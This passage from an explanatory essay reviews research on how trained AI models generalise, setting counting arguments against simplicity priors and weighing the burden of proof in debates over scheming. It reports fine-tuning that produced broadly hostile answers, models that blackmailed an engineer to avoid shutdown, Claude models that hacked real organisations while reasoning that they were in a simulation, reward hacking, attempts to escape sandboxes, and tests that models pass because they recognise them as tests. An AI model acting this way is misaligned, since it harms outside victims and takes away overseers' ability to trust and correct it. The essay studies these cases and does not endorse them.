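Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that does not depend on f. Carlsmith worries that this may be uninformative, because one can always give the most likely functions the shortest descriptions, which makes them simple because they are likely. He finds the Lempel-Ziv results more substantial, since Lempel-Ziv complexity does not depend on how often random weights produce a function.

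Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related complaint about explanations of why networks generalise. The classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that using the word "simplicity" in both cases obscures the lack of a theorem behind the newer explanations.

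One can prove something by assuming that the true function is common among random networks. Pakman and colleagues summarise work from 2024 on guessing networks until one fits all n training examples. Let p be the probability that a single guess computes the true function. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of passing, so

probability of accepting such a network ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ/p

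With 100 examples, ε = 0.1 and p = 1/256 (an 8-bit function), the limit is about 0.7%. An 18-bit function would need about 166 examples to reach the same limit. This explains why networks can generalise despite their flexibility, provided the data follow patterns that random networks often compute. But like other generalisation bounds, this one covers only new cases from the training distribution.

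### Whether counting still does any work

The reviewer who discussed the scattered coins disliked much of Belrose and Pope's essay, but grudgingly rated it +9 because they thought its core point was important. The reviewer reasoned that if training favours simplicity, it should favour simple goals rather than pick at random from a vast list. The simplest goal might still be the wrong one, but the reviewer could not see what a correct argument from counting goals would look like.

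Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that counting goals and weighting them by simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. "The goal is" takes less space to write than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program leaves the goal blank, whatever is in that part of the computer's memory becomes the goal. If the blank has 5 bits, specifying helpfulness uses all of them. Leaving them free allows 32 goals, 31 of which are something else. It would not help either if training always chose the simplest goal of all, which Byrnes imagines might be something like "blackness".

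This works only for an AI that can scheme, because an AI that can't would perform badly in training if it had a random goal. Byrnes accepts that weighting by simplicity makes the ability to deceive and plan ahead less likely, and that untrained networks and GPT-2 lacked that ability. But he thinks that anyone discussing powerful AI has already assumed that training produced it.

He also contrasts the Solomonoff prior, which ignores how long a program takes to run, with a speed prior, which penalises slow programs. Deception takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. A speed prior is therefore evidence against scheming, though Byrnes thinks the evidence might be extremely weak. The reviewer admitted having assumed that networks are closer to a speed prior, and lowered the essay's rating from +9 to +1.

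A third participant thought counting and simplicity were compatible, because one can weight each goal according to its complexity and then add up the weights. This participant thought the unwanted outcomes would vastly outweigh the wanted ones on any reasonable weighting. The reviewer asked what counting contributes if the weights decide the answer. The reviewer also asked why the argument does not rule out image classifiers, or assistants that learn to follow instructions in English and then follow them in other languages too.

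The intended rule's probability depends on how many rival rules fit the data and on how long all the rules are. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a rule's weight, and the intended rule needs 10 bits and has 500 unwanted rivals that fit the data. If each rival needs 20 bits, the intended rule has a probability of 67%. If each needs 17 bits, that falls to 20%. To be confident of the answer, someone would have to know the lengths quite accurately, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure them.

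The success of image classifiers is good evidence against the claim that training never produces what people want. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because more training examples can rule out a mistaken rule for recognising cats but not a capable schemer.

### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith tries to estimate the advantage that simplicity would give to schemers. Any highly capable model, whatever its goal, will need concepts such as honesty to understand the world, so the goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, 50 bits are enough to give each one a different label. At one weight per bit, pointing to a typical concept takes at most about 50 more weights than pointing to the simplest. In a network with a trillion weights, that is one part in 20 billion, which he considers very small.

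The difference is small as a share of the network, but it may still have a large influence on training. If each extra bit halves the probability, as in the 20-bit example, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰. But if training only mildly favours networks that use fewer weights, 50 in a trillion should hardly matter. Carlsmith does not assume that each extra bit halves the probability. The experiments with random networks found a roughly exponential relationship between the complexity of whole functions and their probability, but did not examine goals inside capable systems.

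The strict rule also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing that goal, even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith doubts this. Perhaps concepts that matter in training become simpler for the network to pursue, but that would help the intended goal as well. A schemer may also need extra weights to work out when to cooperate and when to defect.

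Carlsmith sees another difference between learning facts and acquiring goals. A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for that preference to help it find. Simplicity can therefore explain how a network learns to recognise a coin it has never seen, but it gives no reason to expect the network to pursue the coin.

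## Checking the expectations against recorded behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have often trained a language model on one kind of material and then recorded what it did with another. Their results allow a rough test of three expectations about how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations: that it will go on behaving as it did in training, that every possible behaviour is equally likely, and that simpler behaviours are more likely. The test is rough because hardly anyone wrote down beforehand what these expectations implied in a particular case, and anyone who works it out afterwards can easily pick the version that fits the results.

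### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known case involves fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

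The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against what people want from it.

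They also trained several models for comparison, and none misbehaved in a similar way. One learned from secure code and another from examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The most revealing one learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes, so only the assistant's apparent intent was different. Betley and colleagues suggest that this intent, and not just the content of the examples, leads to the broader misbehaviour.

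*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the effect was highly unexpected. This counts against both sides. Sceptics had no reason to expect that training a model on bad code would make it praise Nazis. Those who warn of risk had long predicted that AI would pursue unintended goals, but Betley and colleagues describe this misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

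The most natural reading of the training-like default was that the model would write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave like GPT-4o. That was right for four answers in five, but it failed to predict the other fifth, which was the important result. One could also say that the model had learned to harm users and kept doing so, but the experts in the survey evidently did not read the training that way in advance.

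Spreading probability evenly does worse. If every function that fits the training examples is equally likely, the model should mostly have answered the eight questions with nonsense. If "harmful" and "harmless" are the only two outcomes, the chance of harm is 50% whether or not the users had asked for insecure code, so the method cannot explain why the two models turned out so differently.

A preference for simple rules fits the results best, at least in hindsight. "Harm the user" is a shorter rule than "harm the user when writing code and help otherwise". When users ask for insecure code, "do what the user asks" covers the examples without exceptions. But if training always produced the shortest rule, the first model should have given harmful answers nearly all the time, not 20% of the time.

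Owain Evans, who supervised the research, offers a related explanation. According to the summary of Evans's talk *Emergent Misalignment*, the training encourages malicious behaviour in one area and does nothing to keep the model aligned elsewhere. Other experiments support this. Betley and colleagues cite work in which researchers mixed harmful and harmless examples and found the effect only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples also notably reduced the effect, even when those examples came from a different subject.

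### What predicts the effect

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Some have found internal features that seem to correspond to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad code strengthens these features, which then become active in unrelated conversations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation, not the model taking on an evil character, and that one can predict where it will appear.

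Before the fine-tuning, the researchers run the original model on the training examples and on 822 other prompts, and record its internal activity each time. They then measure how far each prompt's activity is from the average for the training examples. After the fine-tuning, another AI model scores the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as distance increased. The researchers report average scores for groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, so the pattern is more informative about kinds of prompt than about any single prompt.

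The form of the training examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, without changing its content, the model trained on it misbehaved less on ordinary questions. On average, using code instead of advice cut the effect by about half. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, its misbehaviour did not depend on distance.

This makes the training-like default measurable by judging situations as similar when they produce similar activity in the network, rather than when people would call them similar. It answers part of Goodman's riddle, but only for ranking prompts. Distance alone is not enough to predict whether 5% or 50% of the answers to a prompt will be harmful.

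Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closer to predicting rates. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, which means excessive flattery and agreement. For each pair of subjects, the rates for different models and training settings fell close to one line:

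Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe advice on medicine 50% of the time will then give unsafe advice on home repairs about 16% of the time, because −1 + 0.5 × 0 = −1, which converts back to about 16%. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home-repair rate rises to about 31%.

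To test the lines, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the other four. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Some models deviated considerably. After training on extreme sports advice, one had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

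Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slopes. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of a network made them shallower for unsafe advice, so less of the bad behaviour spread. But as with the lines Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, someone has to test other models on the new subject before there is a line to use.

### Training on advice and training on the test

Good behaviour can generalise too. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failures largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model software tools to use. They think that in situations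 the safety training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on dilemmas like those in the tests. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and does not give in reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

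Training on far less similar examples also brought the rate down to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant, which is not under threat and has no tools, gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

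The difference was even clearer in separate audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

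None of the three expectations fits these results well. The training-like default should have been most reliable when the test closely resembled the training, but 10,000 good examples removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. It also gave little reason to think that advising other people would change how the model itself acted, unless "the same behaviour" meant acting on the same principles.

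A preference for simplicity can explain why the advice worked, since "act ethically" is a short rule that covers many kinds of advice. But that rule is also shorter than "act ethically in dilemmas like these". If the reasoning that explains why bad coding spread applied here too, good conduct in test-like dilemmas should have spread to the audits, but it did not. Predicting these results would require knowing which rule is simple for the network, and neither experiment measured that.

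The advice result may not be typical either. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar idea. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and nobody has established which of these explains the different results.

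Developers can evidently make good behaviour spread to new settings, but they cannot yet rely on it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also think the methods might become less effective as models become more capable, though they have seen no evidence of this so far.

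### Exercises that reached the real internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models faced a new situation that nobody had planned. The models were attempting exercises that tested their hacking ability. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real outside organisations. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards used in the released versions.

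Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point, so the stop may have been luck.

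Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what they had done. It also acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real.

Anthropic later simulated such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic advises caution about the exact rates because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

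The models kept trying to finish the task, as they had in training, but anyone who expected them to keep respecting other people's property was wrong. As in CoinRun, the training was consistent with more than one goal, though this time there were real victims. Simplicity seems to favour "finish the exercise" over "finish the exercise unless someone could get hurt". Anyone who considered all conceivable goals equally likely would have expected the models to pursue something unrelated, and none did.

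None of the expectations explains how much the models differed. In the simulated exercise, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic had trained all the models. The company looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. In a related group of tests, models tried to get out of a closed computing environment. Anthropic suspects the differences there come mainly from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training measures success.

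The table lists what each expectation most naturally implied. The entries are reconstructions, and someone on either side could dispute several of them.

| Training, then new situation | Result | Behaves as in training | All behaviours equally likely | Simpler behaviour more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody requested, then everyday questions | 20% harmful answers, up from 0% (Betley and colleagues) | Normal answers; wrong unless "the same" meant harming users | Nonsense; wrong | Harm everywhere; partly right |
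| Insecure code that users requested, then the same questions | No similar misbehaviour (Betley and colleagues) | Normal answers; right | Nonsense; wrong | Doing what users ask; right |
| Good conduct in test-like dilemmas, then the tests and separate audits | 22% to 15% on the tests, no improvement on the audits (Kutasov and colleagues) | Large improvement on the tests; wrong | No effect on either; right about the audits | Improvement on both; mostly wrong |
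| Ethical advice to users, then the AI's own dilemmas | 22% to about 1% (Kutasov and colleagues) | Little effect; wrong unless "the same" meant the same principles | No effect; wrong | Ethical conduct everywhere; right |
| Rewards for completing tasks, then a hacking exercise with real internet access | Attacks on real systems in four incidents (Anthropic) | Finishing the exercise or respecting property; unclear which | Unrelated aims or nonsense; wrong | Finishing the exercise; right |

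The even spread has the worst record, which weakens any argument that relies on it to claim a trained network could do almost anything. The networks' behaviour in new situations was nearly always related to their training. The sceptics' default did better, but it failed in ways that a company would have wanted to know about. Simplicity looks best in the table partly because nobody had to define it beforehand.

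### Forecasts made before training

A fairer test is to record a forecast before training, and several groups did this in 2026. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on these data significantly increase this kind of misbehaviour?" The questions cover 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The answers came from multiple-choice tests given to the models before and after fine-tuning.

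One of their measures of success is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of increased misbehaviour to a randomly chosen case in which it did increase than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the training data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of fine-tuning on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

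Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. An AI model reads the fine-tuning data and rates how strongly and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with the usual frequency of that kind of misbehaviour and the prior tendency towards it of the model being fine-tuned. This method scored 0.801 on data and models that were not used to fit the formula. These models were also more capable than those used to fit it, so the test roughly matched the situation of a developer about to train a stronger system.

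The formula's predictions were modestly better than guessing from the base rate. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so giving every case a 22% chance would produce an average squared error, or Brier score, of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172. The formula scored 0.134, where 0 would be perfect. It has been tested on only one kind of training, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 model traits, such as cooperativeness, spite and power-seeking, one at a time and measured the side effects on the others. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, made without seeing any results, had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the side effects of fine-tuning. Forecasts based on how traits correlate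 in people did about as well, at 0.32. The best predictor was the side effects of the same fine-tuning on other models, at 0.71.

Training models to be more cooperative also made them more inclined to punish and more willing to help with harmful requests. Based on human psychology, we would expect them to become less willing to help with such requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation remains hard to predict.

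A forecast can be right about the direction of a change but far off about its size. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method that examines the data before fine-tuning predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but it appeared 63.4% of the time. Simpler methods that searched the data for keywords or related meanings had predicted no change.

Forecasters can therefore beat chance without a general theory, which weakens the claim that ignorance is total. The better forecasts drew on results from other models or other sets of training data. That gives developers a reason to experiment on small models before training large ones, but these experiments help only if the large model will face situations comparable to those used to test the small ones.

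### Why published cases mislead

Researchers are more likely to publish results that surprise them, as Betley's team did with emergent misalignment, which they found by accident. Researchers rarely write papers about chatbots that were trained on a narrow task and still behaved normally on unrelated ones.

Selective publication can make surprising failures look much more common than they are. Suppose researchers try 1,000 new situations and networks behave surprisingly badly in 50 of them. If 80% of the surprises and 2% of the ordinary results are published, readers will see 40 surprises and 19 ordinary results. Surprises will then make up about two thirds of the published cases, though they were only 5% of the trials.

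Selection can also happen within a study. The 20% rate for emergent misalignment comes from eight questions the team selected. Their original 2025 paper reports a rate of 5.7% on another set of questions, which they had registered in advance. The effect is still real, because the original model hardly ever gave such answers, but it is much smaller.

Systematic studies give a better idea of how often misbehaviour usually occurs. Although most of the training sets that Chen and colleagues used contained deliberately bad examples, in nearly four fifths of the test cases the kind of misbehaviour being measured did not increase significantly. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training for incidents like the four it had already found, and found no others as severe. A sceptic can fairly cite both results.

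Neither one gives the probability of misbehaviour in a new situation. Probably few of the 481 million transcripts involved a model with an impossible task and an open internet connection. As with the rule of succession, the estimate depends on which cases one counts. Some failures also escape notice. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

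Companies may be selective in the opposite direction, since they have a commercial interest in reporting that their safety training works. OpenAI's negative result is useful partly because such results rarely appear. The table above can therefore show what kinds of thing happen when networks are used in new situations, and which expectations are too crude to be right, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating a failure rate.

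### From safe tests to dangerous situations

Even a complete record would leave out the cases that matter most. Carlsmith points out that developers cannot safely test an AI in the most dangerous situations beforehand. To test directly whether an AI would take control if it could, they would have to give it a real chance to do so, which would cause a catastrophe if it did. They have to infer what it would do from situations in which a failure would be tolerable.

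*Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the size of this step with an example from image recognition. Most tests of AI are like taking a network that has learned to recognise forks and showing it a new fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when it runs the world is more like showing the network a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table.

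Developers can simulate dangerous situations, but a model may recognise the simulation. In Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly described the surroundings as simulated. They might have behaved well if the systems had been real. But in the original incidents, Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated and attacked them. Anthropic is unsure how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

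A simple calculation shows how this limits what a good test record can prove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that half of all dangerous models can tell a test from the real thing and always behave well in tests. The other half pass a test 10% of the time, and safe models always pass. If the model passes one test, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.10)/(0.80 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 12%

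Further tests rule out almost all the dangerous models that cannot recognise a test, but none of those that can. The probability that the model is dangerous will therefore never fall below 0.10/0.90, or about 11%, however many tests it passes. Developers would need another kind of evidence to lower it further, such as a way of examining the network's internal workings that does not depend on how it behaves.

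Small tests can also miss failures because they are rare, even without deception. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an attempt to use 44 prompts to forecast the risk of certain bad outputs when a model is in wider use. For each of the eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some scale of use. At the worst scale for each model, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for one model and 246 for another.

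Evidence from safe situations is still very useful. A failure in a harmless test can expose a real weakness, as the fictional blackmail did when it led Anthropic to change its safety training. Investigators can also vary one feature of a situation at a time, which helps identify the differences between a test and the real world that would affect a particular model's behaviour. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, whereas clearer signs that the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5.

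Developers can also practise the step itself on a smaller scale. If they increased a model's powers gradually, as Carlsmith suggests, they could forecast its behaviour before each increase and check the forecast afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they judged their training by tests that did not resemble it. If one forecasting method kept succeeding across many such steps, of different kinds and sizes, developers could reasonably trust it somewhat further. The method would still be untested on the last step, to an AI that could take control and keep it.

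## Deciding who must support which claim

Nobody has tested what an AI would do if it could take control and keep it, yet people on both sides make confident claims about this. Whoever makes such a claim must support it, and the more the claim rules out, the more evidence it needs. For example, predicting that it will rain between 3:10 and 3:20 tomorrow requires much stronger evidence than saying it may rain tomorrow, which rules out hardly anything.

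Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts have to reach practical decisions, while people in a discussion often want only to raise or lower someone's confidence. A discussion therefore doesn't always need a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". Evidence about AI can matter even if it proves nothing by itself, and neither side wins just because the other hasn't proved its case.

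### Arguments from ignorance

Someone who argues from ignorance infers that a statement is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Tuzet (2015) gives the example of arguing that silicone breast implants are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. Inferring that they are safe because nobody has proved them dangerous is no better. The usual objection to such arguments, as Tuzet explains it, is that whether the implants are safe does not depend on what evidence anyone has. In the dispute over AI risk, the two versions are "nobody has shown that advanced AI will turn on people, so it won't" and "nobody has shown that it won't, so it will".

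Scientists nevertheless draw reasonable conclusions from finding nothing. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some of these inferences are legitimate when one treats them as matters of probability, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Much depends on whether the search would have found anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network has a dangerous tendency, and an audit would detect that tendency 90% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to

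(0.20 × 0.10)/(0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

If an audit would detect a dangerous tendency only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of that tendency from 20% to just 19%. The auditors can truthfully report that they found no sign of danger, as they could if a more sensitive audit had found nothing.

*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses the philosopher Douglas Walton's view that when such arguments are fallacious, someone has often reversed the burden of proof when the other side will find it hard to meet, especially because genuine evidence is hard to find. This fits the dispute over AI well, because either side can demand evidence about systems that nobody has built, then treat the lack of an answer as support for its own view.

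Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* also treats an argument from ignorance as acceptable when one of the opposing views is already a useful working assumption. This does not help much with AI, because the two sides disagree about which assumption to start from.

### Confident claims at both ends

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The claim covers every training method, including those that nobody has invented yet. They also write that these preferences are practically impossible to predict. The two statements are consistent, since we can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without predicting the winning number. But we can do so only because we know something about how the lottery works, and nobody knows enough about how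 training selects goals to make a similar prediction about an AI's preferences.

Belrose and Pope are equally bold on the sceptical side, concluding that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Both claims could be true, because an AI could have preferences nobody wanted without scheming to satisfy them.

Refuting counting arguments is not enough to justify a 0.1% probability of scheming. If one reason for expecting scheming turns out to be bad, people should return to the probability they would have given without it. Carlsmith also points out that his report contains other arguments. In one, a network acquires a long-term goal for unrelated reasons, and only afterwards works out that behaving well in training will help it achieve that goal.

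Belrose and Pope do briefly offer some positive evidence. They describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. These points are relevant, but neither supports a figure as low as 0.1%, because models can now write out long chains of reasoning one step at a time, and in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise the behaviour of two models depended heavily on whether they thought their surroundings were real.

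Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, rejected the 0.1% figure in a February 2024 comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that the counting arguments were weak, but thought it was too early to be so confident about how future AI would behave. Developers might, for instance, accidentally reward scheming AIs over honest ones. Belrose answered that he didn't need to address this possibility without a concrete proposal of what it would look like. That would be a fair answer to a claim that training will reward scheming, but Barnett claimed only that it could, and anyone who puts the probability at 0.1% has to allow for ways of being wrong that nobody has described yet.

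A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. For any outcome that someone has argued against,

probability of the outcome ≥ (chance that the argument is mistaken) × (probability of the outcome if it is)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that Belrose and Pope have misunderstood inductive biases, and that scheming would have a probability of 20% in that case. The probability of scheming is then at least 0.2%, twice their limit of 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are mistaken about how training shapes preferences, and that half of all mature AIs would turn out well in that case. A good outcome then has a probability of at least 2.5%, which is low but not negligible. The less people understand about how networks generalise, the more likely any such argument is to be mistaken, so ignorance counts most against the most confident people on either side.

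### What cautious claims require

Carlsmith's own claim is much weaker. He thinks that someone who is uncertain about inductive biases, and looks at a highly capable model with detailed knowledge of its training, should be "pretty worried" that it is a schemer. Someone could be that worried at a probability of 10% or 50%. To support the claim, he has to describe a plausible way for training to produce a schemer and show that nobody has strong evidence that something would prevent it, but he does not have to show that scheming is the most likely result.

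Those who warn of AI risk still have to support their claim, because being unable to rule out an outcome is not a reason to worry about it. Nobody can rule out that the next chatbot will refuse to discuss Portugal, but no one worries about it, partly because it would do little harm and partly because nobody has suggested why it would happen.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many of the methods for studying scheming are not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way about whether current AI systems can scheme. The paper compares this research with earlier attempts to find out whether apes could learn language. Those experiments caused great excitement but failed because the researchers were biased, their methods lacked rigour and they had not made clear what would count as evidence.

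"We do not know" is therefore itself a claim about the quality of the evidence. A critic has to support it by finding faults in particular studies, as the paper sets out to do, and a better experiment could refute it. "We know nothing" would be harder to defend, since forecasters have already predicted some effects of fine-tuning better than chance.

### Whether silence favours the sceptic

A sceptic can object that all this treats the two sides too equally. A detailed hypothesis has a low probability until evidence raises it, which is why people eat a co-worker's cookies without first having them tested for poison. On this view, without evidence either way about whether an AI is plotting against people, one should assume that it isn't.

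The prediction that AI will take over can certainly look detailed. Suppose that the AI has to become capable enough, acquire a goal that conflicts with human interests, hide it, find an opportunity and then succeed. Even if each of the five steps has a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

This is a good reason to doubt any single story about how a catastrophe will happen. But people who warn of risk need not rely on a single story. If there were five independent ways for things to go badly wrong, each with a probability of 10%, the probability of at least one of them would be

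1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

One can also describe the good outcome as a sequence of steps. Developers have to choose suitable training data, the network has to learn the intended goal from it, and the goal has to keep producing good behaviour once the AI has far more power. Which outcome seems unlikely therefore depends partly on which one a writer chooses to break into steps.

A hypothesis can start with a low probability only if some alternative starts with a high one, so the sceptic has to name that alternative and explain why it deserves most of the probability. This is easy with the cookies but harder with an AI that could take control, because there is no comparable record on which to base the starting probabilities.

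### The map of a distant planet

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, thinks the starting point favours the other side. He defended this view in the comments on *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, where he and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed two classic ideas about AI risk. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals would lead a capable AI to take the same dangerous steps, such as acquiring resources. Ngo objected that these ideas establish only that disaster is possible, which is very far from showing that it is the default outcome.

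Kokotajlo replied with a game that uses a strange, many-sided, loaded die. A newcomer first thinks that something bad happens if one particular symbol comes up, then learns that something bad happens unless one particular symbol comes up. The newcomer should now expect a bad result, even though the die is loaded.

Ngo preferred to start from experience with earlier technology, which suggests that people build things that do what they want. Kokotajlo called this "reference class tennis". One could just as well compare AI to an invasive species that displaces existing ones, or to new technologies that worked as intended but had unwanted side effects. Each comparison gives a different default, and someone who knows little about AI has no obvious way to choose among them.

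Kokotajlo also defended the classic arguments by recalling that they were meant to persuade the many people who thought at the time that a sufficiently intelligent AI would naturally be good. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024) explain in *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* that whoever wants to change people's minds about a widely held belief may bear the burden of proof, but that the belief's popularity doesn't make it true. Likewise, refuting a popular belief that AI will be good does not establish that AI will be bad. Ngo similarly said that other people's mistakes do not justify very bold claims.

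Kokotajlo gives the example of the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. Nobody has seen its surface, but one can be very confident that it does not look like a map of Earth, even though Earth is also Earth-sized, because that map is a tiny part of the space of possible surfaces. Kokotajlo thinks good outcomes from AI are also a small part of the possible outcomes, though perhaps not as small, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default.

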